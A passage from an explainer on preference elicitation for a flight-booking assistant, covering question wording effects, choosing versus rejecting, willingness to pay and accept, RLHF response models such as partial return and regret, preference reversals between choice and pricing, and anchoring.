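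The effect of noise depended on its source. If people had fixed weights but made random errors when comparing the two totals, the Bayesian method kept its advantage even with a lot of noise. The logistic response model assumes roughly this kind of error. If people's weights themselves varied from one question to the next, active selection had almost no advantage over random selection. The two kinds of noise can look identical in a single answer, so it may be impossible to tell them apart when each question is answered only once.

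Keswani and colleagues discuss several remedies. A system could discard the first few answers or give older answers less weight, so that recent preferences guide its questions. It could include interactions between features by default and drop those the data don't support, or consider if-then rules alongside weighted sums. It could also use active learning methods designed to withstand noise. Most of these remedies require the designer to know in advance which problem to expect, and a broader model makes it harder to compute a good next question. Discarding early answers also leaves few to learn from when the system can ask only ten questions.

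Their evidence is also limited because every participant in the experiments was a computer program, and most of the preference changes were sudden and happened only once. People's views may drift slowly or swing back and forth, and either could be easier or harder to handle than a sudden switch. Random questions are also a weak baseline. Keswani and colleagues suggest comparing active learning with a fixed list of questions that proved informative for earlier participants, which would keep some of the efficiency without letting one person's early answers determine which questions they get next. But a fixed list doesn't protect against wording that changes people's answers, because everyone who gets the list would be off in the same direction.

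## How the question template shapes the answer

A booking assistant creates each question by inserting flights into a question template, which fixes the wording, layout, units and answer options. Each of these can change the reply.

### The parts of a template

The traveller with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 values the 3 h 2 min saved by taking flight 3 instead of flight 1 at $202, and the avoided stop at $130. Switching is therefore worth $332 to this traveller, and the extra fare is $270. Every question below concerns this trade-off, and a traveller who fits the additive model would reveal the same preference in both versions.

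| Part | One version | Another version | How the reply might move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | Which flight would you choose? | Which flight would you rule out? | People may look for advantages when choosing and drawbacks when ruling out |
| Reference point | You have flight 1. What would you pay to switch to flight 3? | You have flight 3. What refund would you need to switch to flight 1? | Losing the faster flight may feel worse than never having had it |
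| Units | $270 more for the trip | $1.48 more per minute saved | The smaller figure may look cheap |
| Order | Flight 1 listed first | Flight 3 listed first | Undecided people may take whatever comes first |
| Answer options | The two flights | The two flights, "about equal" and "don't know" | People without a clear preference no longer have to pick |
| Scale labels | 0 means "not at all good" | 0 means "very bad" | A mediocre flight belongs near the bottom of one scale and the middle of the other |

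Order is the easiest of these to control. Suppose a fifth of travellers always pick the first flight listed, and 62 percent of the rest prefer flight 3. Flight 3 then gets 70 percent of the answers when it is listed first and 50 percent when it is listed second. Randomising the order removes the bias towards either flight, but the resulting average of 60 percent still slightly understates the preference for flight 3.

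"I don't know" and "about equal" are different answers, and a template that offers only one of them will collect both kinds of reply under the same label. A traveller who answers "about equal" has compared the flights and found little difference between them, while one who answers "I don't know" may have no opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews survey research showing that many people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changes the distribution of replies.

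Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that people can interpret the same word differently. One person may call a chatbot response "helpful" because it is informative, and another because it is emotionally supportive. Each may answer consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal the problem. Labels on a rating scale carry similar risks. For an experiment on choosing and rejecting in *Accentuation and compatibility*, Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021) labelled the scale from "very bad" to "very good". They avoided asking how "attractive" each option was because people might associate that word with choosing.

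### Choosing and rejecting

With two options, choosing one is logically the same as rejecting the other. Shafir (1993), in *Choosing versus rejecting*, found that people did not treat the two as equivalent. In his best-known problem, participants imagined serving on the jury in a custody case. Parent A was unremarkable, with average income, health and working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a relatively stable social life. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also minor health problems, a lot of work-related travel and an extremely active social life. When asked which parent should get custody, 64 percent said B. When another group was asked which parent should be denied custody, 55 percent said B. These figures add up to 119 percent, but they would add up to 100 if the wording made no difference.

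Shafir attributed this to compatibility, meaning that people give more weight to strengths when choosing and to weaknesses when rejecting. Parent B, the "enriched" option, has more of both. Flight 2 is similar because it is fast and nonstop but very expensive, while flight 3 is average on everything. If an assistant asks "Which of these should I remove?", the traveller might therefore reject a flight they would have booked if asked to pick one.

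Later attempts to reproduce the effect mostly failed. Many Labs 2, an international replication project, reran the custody problem in 2018 and found a small effect in the opposite direction, according to *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in FORRT's register of replications. Chandrashekar and colleagues then gave all eight of Shafir's problems to 1,026 people online. The table shows the percentages who chose and rejected the enriched option in the seven two-option problems.

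| Problem | Shafir (1993) | Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Child custody | 64 + 55 = 119 | 54.3 + 47.5 = 101.8 |
| Vacation | 67 + 48 = 115 | 44.4 + 51.4 = 95.8 |
| Course | 75 + 35 = 110 | 54.5 + 40.6 = 95.1 |
| Lottery, first pair | 75 + 50 = 125 | 81.7 + 31.3 = 113.0 |
| Lottery, second pair | 77 + 40 = 117 | 85.2 + 33.4 = 118.6 |
| Ice cream | 72 + 45 = 117 | 56.4 + 46.9 = 103.3 |
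| Election | 21 + 92 = 113 | 9.3 + 70.9 = 80.2 |

The effect replicated only in the two lottery problems. It reversed in the election problem and in a problem with three lotteries, and the remaining four problems showed no effect.

The wording still mattered in the new data, though not as Shafir predicted. In the election problem, 91 percent voted for candidate A, but only 71 percent kept A when asked whom to vote against. In the second lottery pair, 85 percent chose the favourite and 67 percent kept it. Both times the favourite's lead shrank when people had to reject an option. Douglas Wedell's accentuation hypothesis, proposed in 1997, offers an explanation. It holds that people feel a greater need to justify a choice than a rejection, so differences between options count for more when they choose. *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*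 (2024) defends this explanation of the two studies.

Careless reading would produce much the same pattern. If a quarter of the people asked to reject an option misread the question and marked the one they liked, support for the election favourite would fall from 91 to 70 percent, and for the lottery favourite from 85 to 68. The same assumption comes within three points of the result in every other two-option problem except the course. This doesn't prove that a quarter of participants misread the question, but it means these percentages can't establish accentuation either.

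Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, replied that the meaning of the old descriptions had changed. In new surveys, people rated several of parent A's supposedly neutral attributes, such as average working hours, as clearly positive. "Lots of work-related travel" had been neutral in 2017 and was negative again by 2022. Shafir and Cheek wrote two updated versions of the custody problem and tested them on 552 and 564 people. In the first, 71 percent awarded custody to the enriched parent and 57 percent denied it, so the two percentages sum to 128. In the second, they sum to 119.

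A shrinking lead can't explain the first of those results, because the majority changed sides. Careless reading could explain it only if about two-thirds of the group had misread the question. The effect therefore seems real for options whose strengths and weaknesses researchers have carefully balanced. How often it affects ordinary options is much less clear, since the original wording didn't have its supposed effect in most of the 2021 problems. A designer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount, so using the same verb throughout is safer than mixing "keep" and "remove".

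### Paying and accepting

Willingness to accept is the lowest price at which a person would give something up. The example traveller should pay up to $332 to move from flight 1 to flight 3 and accept a refund of $332 to move back. In many experiments, however, people who own an object ask more for it than others offer. The usual explanation is the endowment effect, in which owning something makes us value it more because we feel its loss more strongly than its gain.

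Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions*, suspected that the participants had misunderstood the procedure. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, which many experiments use, a seller states the lowest price they would take, and the experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least the stated price, the seller sells at the offered price. Otherwise they keep the object.

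Stating one's true value is the best strategy, because the draw alone determines the payment and asking for more never raises it. If our traveller asks for $400 and the draw is $350, they miss a sale that would have left them $18 better off. But someone used to haggling may still ask high as a seller and bid low as a buyer, which produces a gap between the two prices even if owning the ticket doesn't change how much they value it.

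The gap between buying and selling prices for mugs disappeared when Plott and Zeiler combined several controls that earlier experimenters had used separately, including training in the mechanism, paid practice rounds and anonymity. In their 2011 *Reply*, they said that procedures designed to control misconceptions could turn the gap for goods like mugs "on and off".

Other results make it hard to attribute the whole gap to misunderstanding. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) reassessed the study and drew attention to data that Plott and Zeiler had collected but left out of the 2005 paper. In those data, people still asked more to sell lotteries than they would pay for them, even under the same procedures. New experiments confirmed that the gap persisted for lotteries but not for mugs. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, reported that they could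 not replicate the original result. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* tests the explanation more directly by analysing only people who gave strong evidence of understanding the mechanism, and it still finds the effect.

Procedure clearly affects the two prices, but better instructions may not make them equal. A booking assistant also has no time to give travellers training and paid practice rounds. To find out what a traveller would pay for a faster flight, it should ask about paying, and it should ask about a refund only when it may offer one.

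### What people judge when they compare behaviour

Plott and Zeiler trained people to understand a question. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) went further and tried to make people's answers fit the learning system's model of how people respond. When people compare two short paths through behaviour that unfolds over many steps, the system has to assume what they are judging.

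The commonest assumption is partial return, the sum of the rewards collected along the path. The alternative is regret, the amount by which the path falls short of the best possible decisions. If V*(s) is the best total reward still available from position s, and nothing happens by chance, then

regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

In the experimenters' main game, a van loses a point for each ordinary move, gains one for reaching a square with a coin, and gets 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose it starts ten moves away, so V*(start) is 50 − 10 = 40. Path A takes the van two squares closer. It scores −2, but the van can still finish with 40, so the path's regret is zero. Path B goes two squares in the wrong direction but ends on a coin. It scores −1, but the van now needs 12 more moves, so its best possible final score is −1 + 50 − 12 = 37 and the path's regret is 40 − 37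 = 3.

Both models put their figures into the logistic formula. With β set to 1, the partial-return model predicts that 73 percent of people will prefer B, while the regret model predicts that 95 percent will prefer A. If people judge by regret but the system assumes they judge by partial return, the system may mistake a move's contribution to the eventual result for an immediate reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines that error. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) had already found in experiments that regret described people's preferences better than partial return did, and had suggested nudging people towards whichever model a system uses.

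### Three ways of changing the answers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught every participant the game's scoring rules, then asked them to compare short paths, usually three moves long. They tried three interventions. The first displayed each path's partial return or regret beside it. This requires knowing the true rewards, so it only tests whether people will use such figures. The second trained people to calculate one of the two quantities, gave them practice with feedback, and had them apply it. The third changed only the question.

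The control group in this last experiment saw "Which path do you prefer?" The partial-return group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the regret group saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers had proposed several wordings and chosen these by a ranked vote among themselves.

The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the target model when it simply picks the better path, without random error.

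| Intervention | Target model | People (treated / control) | Control | Treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed figures | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displayed figures | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
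| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question only | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question only | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Asking about "immediate outcomes" raised agreement with partial return by about ten points. The "decision-making" question had no detectable effect. Agreement with regret fell slightly, although the paper's summary lists a non-significant improvement. People who saw the plain question already agreed with regret 70 percent of the time, so there was less room for improvement.

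The experimenters also tried a version of the game with tunnels that send the van to a random place. Because chance can give a good decision a bad result, they added a third model, change in expected return, which counts where the van happened to end up. The question written for this model, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", raised agreement with it from 67.8 to 69.4 percent, which was not significant. On a more sensitive measure, the question significantly shifted answers towards regret instead of the intended model. The "decision-making" question lowered agreement with regret from 65.9 to 61.2 percent.

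These experiments are small. In the question experiment, the researchers excluded 33 of 60 participants for failing comprehension and attention checks, and stopped at nine per group because they could not find a tenth suitable person for one group. Each group gave roughly 440 usable answers, and the researchers counted answers rather than people in the significance tests, so nine people with unusual habits could have more influence than the p-values indicate. Exclusions were also uneven in the training experiment, with nine of 19 people excluded from the control group but only one of 11 from the regret group.

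### Better measurement or manufactured agreement

The argument for steering people is that "Which path do you prefer?" is ambiguous. Someone could reasonably compare the paths by the points collected so far or by the van's prospects, and the system can't tell which they used. Telling people which quantity to judge is like asking for a price in dollars per hour instead of "a price". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they want to change how people express their rewards, not the rewards themselves.

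The trained groups, though, were answering a question about the rules they had just learned rather than about their preferences. The partial-return group's final question was "which path has the highest score so far?", which has a correct answer under those rules. Asked how often they agreed that this made a path better, they averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The regret group averaged 6.3 for its own rule. Some people were evidently applying a rule they only half accepted, so the resulting rise in agreement with the model is weak evidence of what they wanted.

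Closer agreement didn't always help the system learn the right rewards either. After partial-return training, the system often failed to learn rewards that led to good driving, despite the 22-point gain in agreement. Almost all the comparisons involved two paths of three moves. Adding the same amount to the reward for every move raises both totals equally, so the answers don't show whether a move loses a point or earns one. A van that earns points for moving has no reason to reach its destination. Performance improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one path reached the destination early.

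The question experiment was more encouraging, because with either reworded question the system more often learned rewards that led to near-optimal driving. But the tests used repeated splits of the same few hundred answers, so they don't independently confirm the result. They were also possible only because the experimenters had set the true rewards. Nobody knows a real traveller's true rewards, so a better fit to the response model could mean either that the question is clearer or that the traveller has learned to give the expected kind of answer.

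D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, harmless, honest?* that developers should treat human feedback as a survey and disclose much more about how they collect it. They should include the exact wording of the questions, because the same answers can imply different rewards depending on what people thought they were judging. A developer could also ask one group the plain question and another the reworded one, then check whether the rewards learned from each group favour the same behaviour.

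Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest asking people separately about the outcome and the decision. Winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying the ticket may still be a bad decision. Asking both questions would record both judgements, whereas steering everyone towards one model discards one of them. The distinction hardly matters for most chatbot training, since people judge a single response. It matters more for an assistant that spends an hour searching, books a risky connection and happens to get the traveller home on time.

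## Why choosing, matching and pricing reveal different preferences

A booking assistant can ask a traveller to pick one of two flights, to name the fare that would make the two equally good, or to put a price on an hour saved. These requests use different response modes, or forms the answer must take. A system that combines such answers assumes that all three reveal the same preference, an assumption called procedure invariance.

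Psychologists have tested procedure invariance with bets, which are easy to describe exactly. Someone who prefers bet A to bet B should also ask a higher price for A, provided they prefer more money to less.

### Bets that people choose but price lower

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets to lead people to break this rule. In one pair, the high-probability bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The high-payoff bet gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. The two bets have almost identical average payouts, $3.95 and $3.94. Lichtenstein and Slovic's earlier work suggested that people choose between bets mainly by the probabilities but price them mainly by the amounts of money, so they expected people to choose the first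 bet and put a higher price on the second.

In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair and, about an hour later, stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. The second experiment used buying prices instead. In the third, 14 students received long individual instructions, answered everything three times and played the bets for money. The percentages below come from the proportions Lichtenstein and Slovic report.

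| Experiment | Chose the high-probability bet | Of those choices, priced the other bet higher | Opposite reversal, among choices of the high-payoff bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 53% | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 57% | 56% | 11% |

Most of the discrepancy came from the high-payoff bets. Selling prices averaged $3.56 above the expected payout for these bets and seven cents below it for the high-probability bets. A price of $7 may seem modest for a bet that could pay $16, but few people would ask that much for a bet that pays at most $4. When people were asked for buying prices instead, the average for the high-payoff bets fell to four cents below the expected payout, and reversals became less common.

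An interview transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic circulated shows how stable the conflict could be in one person. Three times, a student chose a 35/36 chance of 400 points over an 11/36 chance of 1,600 points. Three other times, he priced the bets, putting the first at 400 points each time and the second at 500, 650 and 550. Each set of answers ranks the bets the same way every time, so in that respect it passes the repeat test described earlier, but the two sets give opposite rankings.

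A student with such answers could lose points without playing a bet. The experimenter could sell him the high-payoff bet for 550 points, exchange it for the high-probability bet he prefers, then buy that one back for 400, leaving him with no bet and 150 fewer points. The experimenters interviewed 11 of the 14 students in the third experiment. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about this series of trades, and two insisted that their original answers reflected their feelings. The interviewers became more directive when students resisted, so some students may have changed their answers out of politeness.

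In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the work in a Las Vegas casino. Patrons showed the same reversals, including with bets that lose money on average.

### What happened when economists paid for good answers

Many economists suspected that students had not thought hard about imaginary money. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They paid one group a flat fee and based the other group's earnings on its answers. Among people who chose the high-probability bet, 56 percent of those paid a flat fee priced the other bet higher, compared with 70 percent of those whose earnings depended on their answers.

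Incentives didn't eliminate reversals. The claim that they make reversals worse became famous, but the evidence for it is weak. The reversal percentages depend on the share of people who chose the high-probability bet, which was 48 percent in the flat-fee group and 36 percent in the group with incentives. As a proportion of all choices, reversals came to 27 and 25 percent, which is practically the same.

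### What a saved life costs

People show the same kind of inconsistency when no gamble is involved. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic gave people pairs of options in which one was better on the more important attribute and the other on the less important one. Some participants chose between the options, and others answered a matching question about the same pair.

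| Problem | Option X | Option Y | Chose X | Preferred X, inferred from matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road safety programme | 500 deaths a year, $55 million | 570 deaths a year, $12 million | 67% | 4% |
| Hiring an engineer | Technical knowledge 86, human relations 76 | Technical knowledge 78, human relations 91 | 65% | 34% |

Suppose an official says that programme X would be exactly as good as Y if X cost $40 million. X actually costs $55 million, so the official should prefer Y. In the road safety problem, 96% of the matching answers implied a preference for Y, but two-thirds of the people who chose directly picked X.

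These answers also imply a price for a saved life. Programme X prevents 70 more deaths than Y and costs $43 million more, so an official who chooses X appears to value a saved life at about $614,000 or more. But if the same official gives $40 million as the matching figure, they would pay only $28 million extra to prevent those deaths, or $400,000 per life. A third programme that saves 50 people for $25 million, or $500,000 per life, would be worth funding at the value implied by the choice but not at the value implied by the match. The official is hypothetical, because the study gave the two tasks to different people. But 67 percent of the choosers favoured X, compared with 4 percent of the matchers, so many people would presumably have contradicted themselves if they had done both tasks.

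The contingent-weighting model represents this by letting the weights depend on the response mode. For an option with x on the more important attribute and y on the less important one, the value in response mode m is

V(x, y; m) = aₘx + bₘy

where aₘ and bₘ are the weights that apply in that mode. Here x is the number of deaths avoided and y is money saved in millions of dollars, so aₘ/bₘ is the price of a life. The official's ratio is at least 0.614 when choosing and 0.4 when matching. The prominence effect is the finding that a/b tends to be higher in choice than in matching, or in other words that the more important attribute counts for more when people choose.

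In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting* (2022), Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues tested this effect in medicine, predicting that people would put health before cost when choosing between treatments. Participants first used matching to make two treatments equally good in their view, then chose between them. A large majority chose the treatment that was better for health, though the choices should have split fairly evenly if the matching answers had reflected their preferences. Experts in health-care priorities did the same.

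### Units, strategies and goals

The contingent-weighting model describes a change in weights but doesn't explain why it happens. One explanation is scale compatibility, the idea that an attribute gets more weight when it has the same units as the answer. A price is in dollars, so dollar payoffs should count for more in pricing than in choice.

Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this first on predictions in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*. Students saw the previous year's market value, in dollars, of 12 large companies and each company's rank by current profits. Both groups of students predicted this year's market value, one in dollars and the other as a rank. The previous year's market value had a relative weight of 0.64 in the dollar predictions and 0.32 in the rank predictions.

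For bets, the model multiplies the chance of winning, P, by the prize X raised to a power k, and k may be higher in pricing than in choice. Suppose a high-probability bet offers an 8/9 chance of $4 and a high-payoff bet offers a 1/9 chance of $40. The high-probability bet has the higher value only when k is below about 0.90. Someone whose k is 0.8 when choosing will take that bet, because it is worth $3.45 in cash to them and the high-payoff bet is worth $2.57. If their k rises to 1 when they name prices, they will price the bets at $3.56 and $4.44. The change adds 11 cents to the high-probability bet and $1.87 to the high-payoff bet, which reverses their order. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, reports that 71 percent of people chose the high-probability bet and 67 percent priced the high-payoff bet higher, so at least 38 percent must have done both.

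To find what caused the reversals, Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman offered people a sum of cash between their two prices. Suppose someone chooses the high-probability bet but prices it at $3.50 and the high-payoff bet at $5, and is then offered $4.25. If they prefer the $4.25 to the high-payoff bet, they overpriced that bet. If they prefer the high-probability bet to the $4.25, they underpriced it. If neither is true, their choices are circular, because they prefer the high-payoff bet to the cash and the cash to the high-probability bet, yet chose the high-probability bet over the high-payoff one. Slovic and colleagues report that overpricing of the high-payoff bet was the main cause, while circular choices and underpricing each accounted for less than 10 percent of the reversals.

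Scale compatibility also predicts that reversals should be rarer when the prizes aren't money. When Slovic and colleagues replaced cash prizes with things like cinema passes and a trip to Hawaii, reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent. They then offered payments without risk, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. Participants chose the earlier payment 74 percent of the time but priced it higher only 25 percent of the time, so reversals don't require gambles. Another group rated each payment from 0 to 20 instead of pricing it, and the earlier one was rated higher 76 percent of the time, so evaluating options one at a time wasn't the cause.

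But scale compatibility can't explain everything in their last experiment. Two hundred people evaluated pairs of bets by choice, by pricing and by one of two kinds of matching. Here are the percentages of answers favouring the high-probability bet:

| Response mode | Favoured the high-probability bet |
|---|---|
| Choice | 76% |
| Matching, by filling in a probability | 73% |
| Matching, by filling in a payoff | 47% |
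| Pricing | 37% |

Scale compatibility predicts the gap between the two kinds of matching, since only the units of the answer differ. A choice has no units, so on that account alone the figure for choice should have fallen between 47 and 73 percent. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the prominence effect also affected the answers, and that people treat the probability of winning as the more important attribute of a bet. This fits the numbers, though they admit they had previously seen no reason to assume it.

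Strategy compatibility is one explanation for the prominence effect. When a task calls for a qualitative answer, people can use a qualitative strategy, such as picking the option that is best on the most important attribute. When they have to give a quantity, they have to think about how much of one attribute is worth how much of another. Fischer and Hawkins tested this in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* by adding other response modes. The option that was better on the most important attribute did best in choices and in judgements of how strongly people preferred one option, worst in matching and in judgements of monetary value, and in between in ratings.

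In 1999, Gregory Fischer and colleagues proposed that the weight people give each attribute depends on the goal of the task. People who need to tell options apart look for a decisive difference, and the most important attribute is a natural place to find one, whereas people who need to make options equal have to consider every attribute. For ordinary choice and matching, this account predicts the same results as strategy compatibility. The two accounts should differ for a series of bound queries that narrows down a traveller's price for an hour. Each answer is a yes or no, so strategy compatibility predicts results like those of choice. But if the traveller realises that the questions are meant to find a point of indifference, the task-goal account predicts results closer to those of matching.

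### A change in the arithmetic

The explanations so far use the same formula for every task and change only its weights. *A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals* (Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum, 1992) argues that people may use a different formula for each task. In this theory, a person feels the same about a 5 percent chance and a $50 prize in both tasks, but adds those subjective values when rating a bet and multiplies them when pricing it.

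Their first experiment used 36 bets that combined six probabilities with six prizes. Some students rated the bets from 0 to 80, while others said what they would pay to play them. In one version, a 94 percent chance of $3 had an average rating of 55, compared with 42 for a 5 percent chance of $56.70. But its average price was lower, at $2.03 compared with $3.12.

Differences in weights could produce that reversal, so Mellers and colleagues looked at the whole pattern of prices and ratings. With a 94 percent chance of winning, raising the prize from $3 to $56.70 lifted the average price from $2.03 to $36.68. With a 5 percent chance, people priced even the largest prize at only $3.12, so the same increase could add at most $3.12. A bigger prize therefore raised the price more when the chance of winning was higher, as it would if people were multiplying prize by probability. In the ratings,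 a bigger prize added roughly the same number of points whatever the probability, as it would if people were adding the two.

A more exact test compares the effects of raising the prize from $3 to $9.70 and from $17.50 to $56.70. Contingent weighting can make money matter more in one task than in the other, but it multiplies both effects by the same factor, so the same increase must have the larger effect in both tasks. Mellers and colleagues put each task on a scale where the effects of probability and prize add up, and found that the first increase had the larger effect on prices and the second had the larger effect on ratings. Their theory predicts such a change because, in it, people multiply probability and prize when pricing but add them when rating. Multiplication depends on the ratios between prizes, which are about 3.2 for both increases, while addition depends on the differences,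 which are $6.70 and $39.20.

This is strong evidence against the simple contingent-weighting model for ratings and prices, though the experiment included no direct choices. The additive rule doesn't always hold either, since more people seemed to multiply when rating a set of bets that included losses. Mellers and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by James Shanteau also found a multiplicative pattern in ratings, and suggest that the labels on his scale may have been responsible. The top of the scale was labeled "Sure Thing to Win $75", which could have led people to think in terms of cash. Changing the labels on a rating scale may therefore change the calculation people do, as well as the ratings they give.

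### Could it be noise or the payment rule?

To see whether mistakes alone could produce the reversals, suppose a proportion p of true preferences favour the high-probability bet, and people misreport their preference with probability r when choosing and s when pricing. The proportion of answers showing the predicted reversal, minus the proportion showing the opposite one, is then

(2p − 1)(s − r)

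If true preferences are evenly split, or if the two tasks are equally error-prone, the model predicts that reversals are equally common in both directions. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 42.5 percent of all answers were reversals in one direction and 3.1 percent were reversals in the other, a difference of 39 percentage points. They solved the model for p(1 − p) and got 0.295, which is impossible because that product can't exceed 0.25.

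An extreme version of the noise explanation still comes close to matching the results, but it assumes that participants chose at random, and they didn't. If everyone truly valued the high-payoff bet more, chose at random and misreported 12 percent of their prices, 44 percent of answers would show the predicted reversal and 6 percent the opposite one. Participants rated the strength of their preferences at 2.9 on average, on a scale from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"), and their preferences were just as strong when their prices contradicted their choices. In the second experiment, they chose the high-probability bet 73 percent of the time when the other bet had the larger possible loss, and 34 percent of the time when the other bet had the smaller one. The size of the loss had no such effect on their prices, and random errors can't explain that difference.

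Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) used a more general model, in which a person's preferences can vary from one occasion to the next. They found regular patterns within choices and within valuations, but the preferences people expressed still differed systematically between the two kinds of task. Collins and James (2015) argue that response mode and random variation together explain the reversals. That seems the most reasonable view, since the rarer reversals in the opposite direction look like mistakes, but the excess in the predicted direction does not.

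The payment rule may also contribute to the reversals. Most of the experiments with real money used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, which people may treat as haggling, as Plott and Zeiler suspected for mugs. A seller who habitually asks too much can inflate the price more when the prize is $16 than when it is $4. This may explain part of the difference between selling and buying prices, but people also reversed their preferences when no money was at stake and when they were buying. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman avoided the mechanism by using the stated prices only to see which bet a person had priced higher, then letting the person play that bet. People had nothing to gain by exaggerating, but they still reversed their preferences.

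Experience may do more than a better payment rule to bring people's prices into line with their choices. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, compared the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism with an auction in which the winner's own bid does not set the price. Results were similar in the first round but differed by the fifth, when auction bids largely matched choices. Bidders may have learned what the bets were worth to them, or they may have followed the prices other people set. Either way, a booking assistant that asks for a price only once gets the equivalent of a first-round bid.

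### What a designer can conclude

Suppose a traveller picks flight 3 over flight 1, paying at least $89 per hour saved if we ignore stops, but says an hour is worth $60. Noise may explain the whole difference, so a designer should first repeat both questions in a slightly different form. If the traveller again picks the faster flight and says $60, the two answers probably do conflict.

Choices are probably the better guide to what people will pick from a list, as when a traveller eventually chooses a flight. But a person who chooses road safety programme X may have looked at the deaths and hardly considered the cost. They might have chosen X at $80 million too, so their choice doesn't show that they thought saving a life was worth $614,000. Matching makes people consider the trade-off, which helps when an official has to spread a budget over many programmes. Its answers depend on the units,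 though. Support for the high-probability bet rose from 47 to 73 percent when people filled in a probability instead of a payoff, and we can't tell from those data which figure is right.

The system could estimate one set of weights for choices and another for prices, which would improve its predictions in both modes. But this wouldn't show which set reflects the person's true preferences, because the model would fit equally well whichever set it treated as biased. Slovic and colleagues hold that people partly construct their preferences while answering, in which case there may be no earlier value for either answer to match.

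The system can still use the disagreement to decide when to ask the traveller. A flight that saves an hour for $40 is worth booking by either answer, because $40 is below both $60 and $89. At $75, the flight is too expensive by the stated price but acceptable by the earlier choice. At $150, it is too expensive by the stated price, and the earlier choice doesn't help, because it showed only that the traveller would pay at least $89. The assistant can book the $40 flight without another question and show the traveller the conflict over the $75 one: "You said an hour is worth $60, but you picked a flight that cost $89 per hour saved. Would you pay $75 here?" The traveller may revise the price, regret the earlier choice or mention that they were avoiding the second stop, which the $89 figure had left out.

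## Anchored prices and whether people hold a stored value

An assistant might ask a traveller, "Would you pay $100 to save an hour?" A traveller who already has a price in mind can compare it with $100, but the figure may influence one who works out a price only when asked. The $100 is an anchor, a number that carries no relevant information but may pull the answer towards it.

Psychologists first studied anchors with factual questions. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. Higher numbers led to higher estimates. Few people know that percentage, so they had to guess. It would be more surprising if a random number changed what people would pay for a box of chocolates, since they only need to know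 how much they want it.

### Prices that follow a social security number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested this on 55 business students in the first meeting of a market research course. They showed the students six products with an average retail price of about $70, without mentioning prices. Each student converted the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. Any of these answers could lead to a real purchase, and the researchers applied the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism described earlier to the stated maximums.

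The table compares the average prices from the fifth of students with the lowest numbers and the fifth with the highest.

| Product | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth | Ratio | Correlation between number and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 3.0 | 0.42 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 3.5 | 0.52 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 3.2 | 0.33 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 3.2 | 0.33 |
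| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 2.3 | 0.32 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 2.2 | 0.42 |

Each fifth contains only about 11 students, so the ratios are rough. The correlations are also imprecise, because with 55 people a measured correlation of 0.42 is compatible with a true one between about 0.17 and 0.61.

The students were much more consistent about which products they valued more. Over 95 percent put a higher price on the keyboard than on the trackball, and on the rare wine than on the average one. They seemed to know the order within each category but not the amounts.

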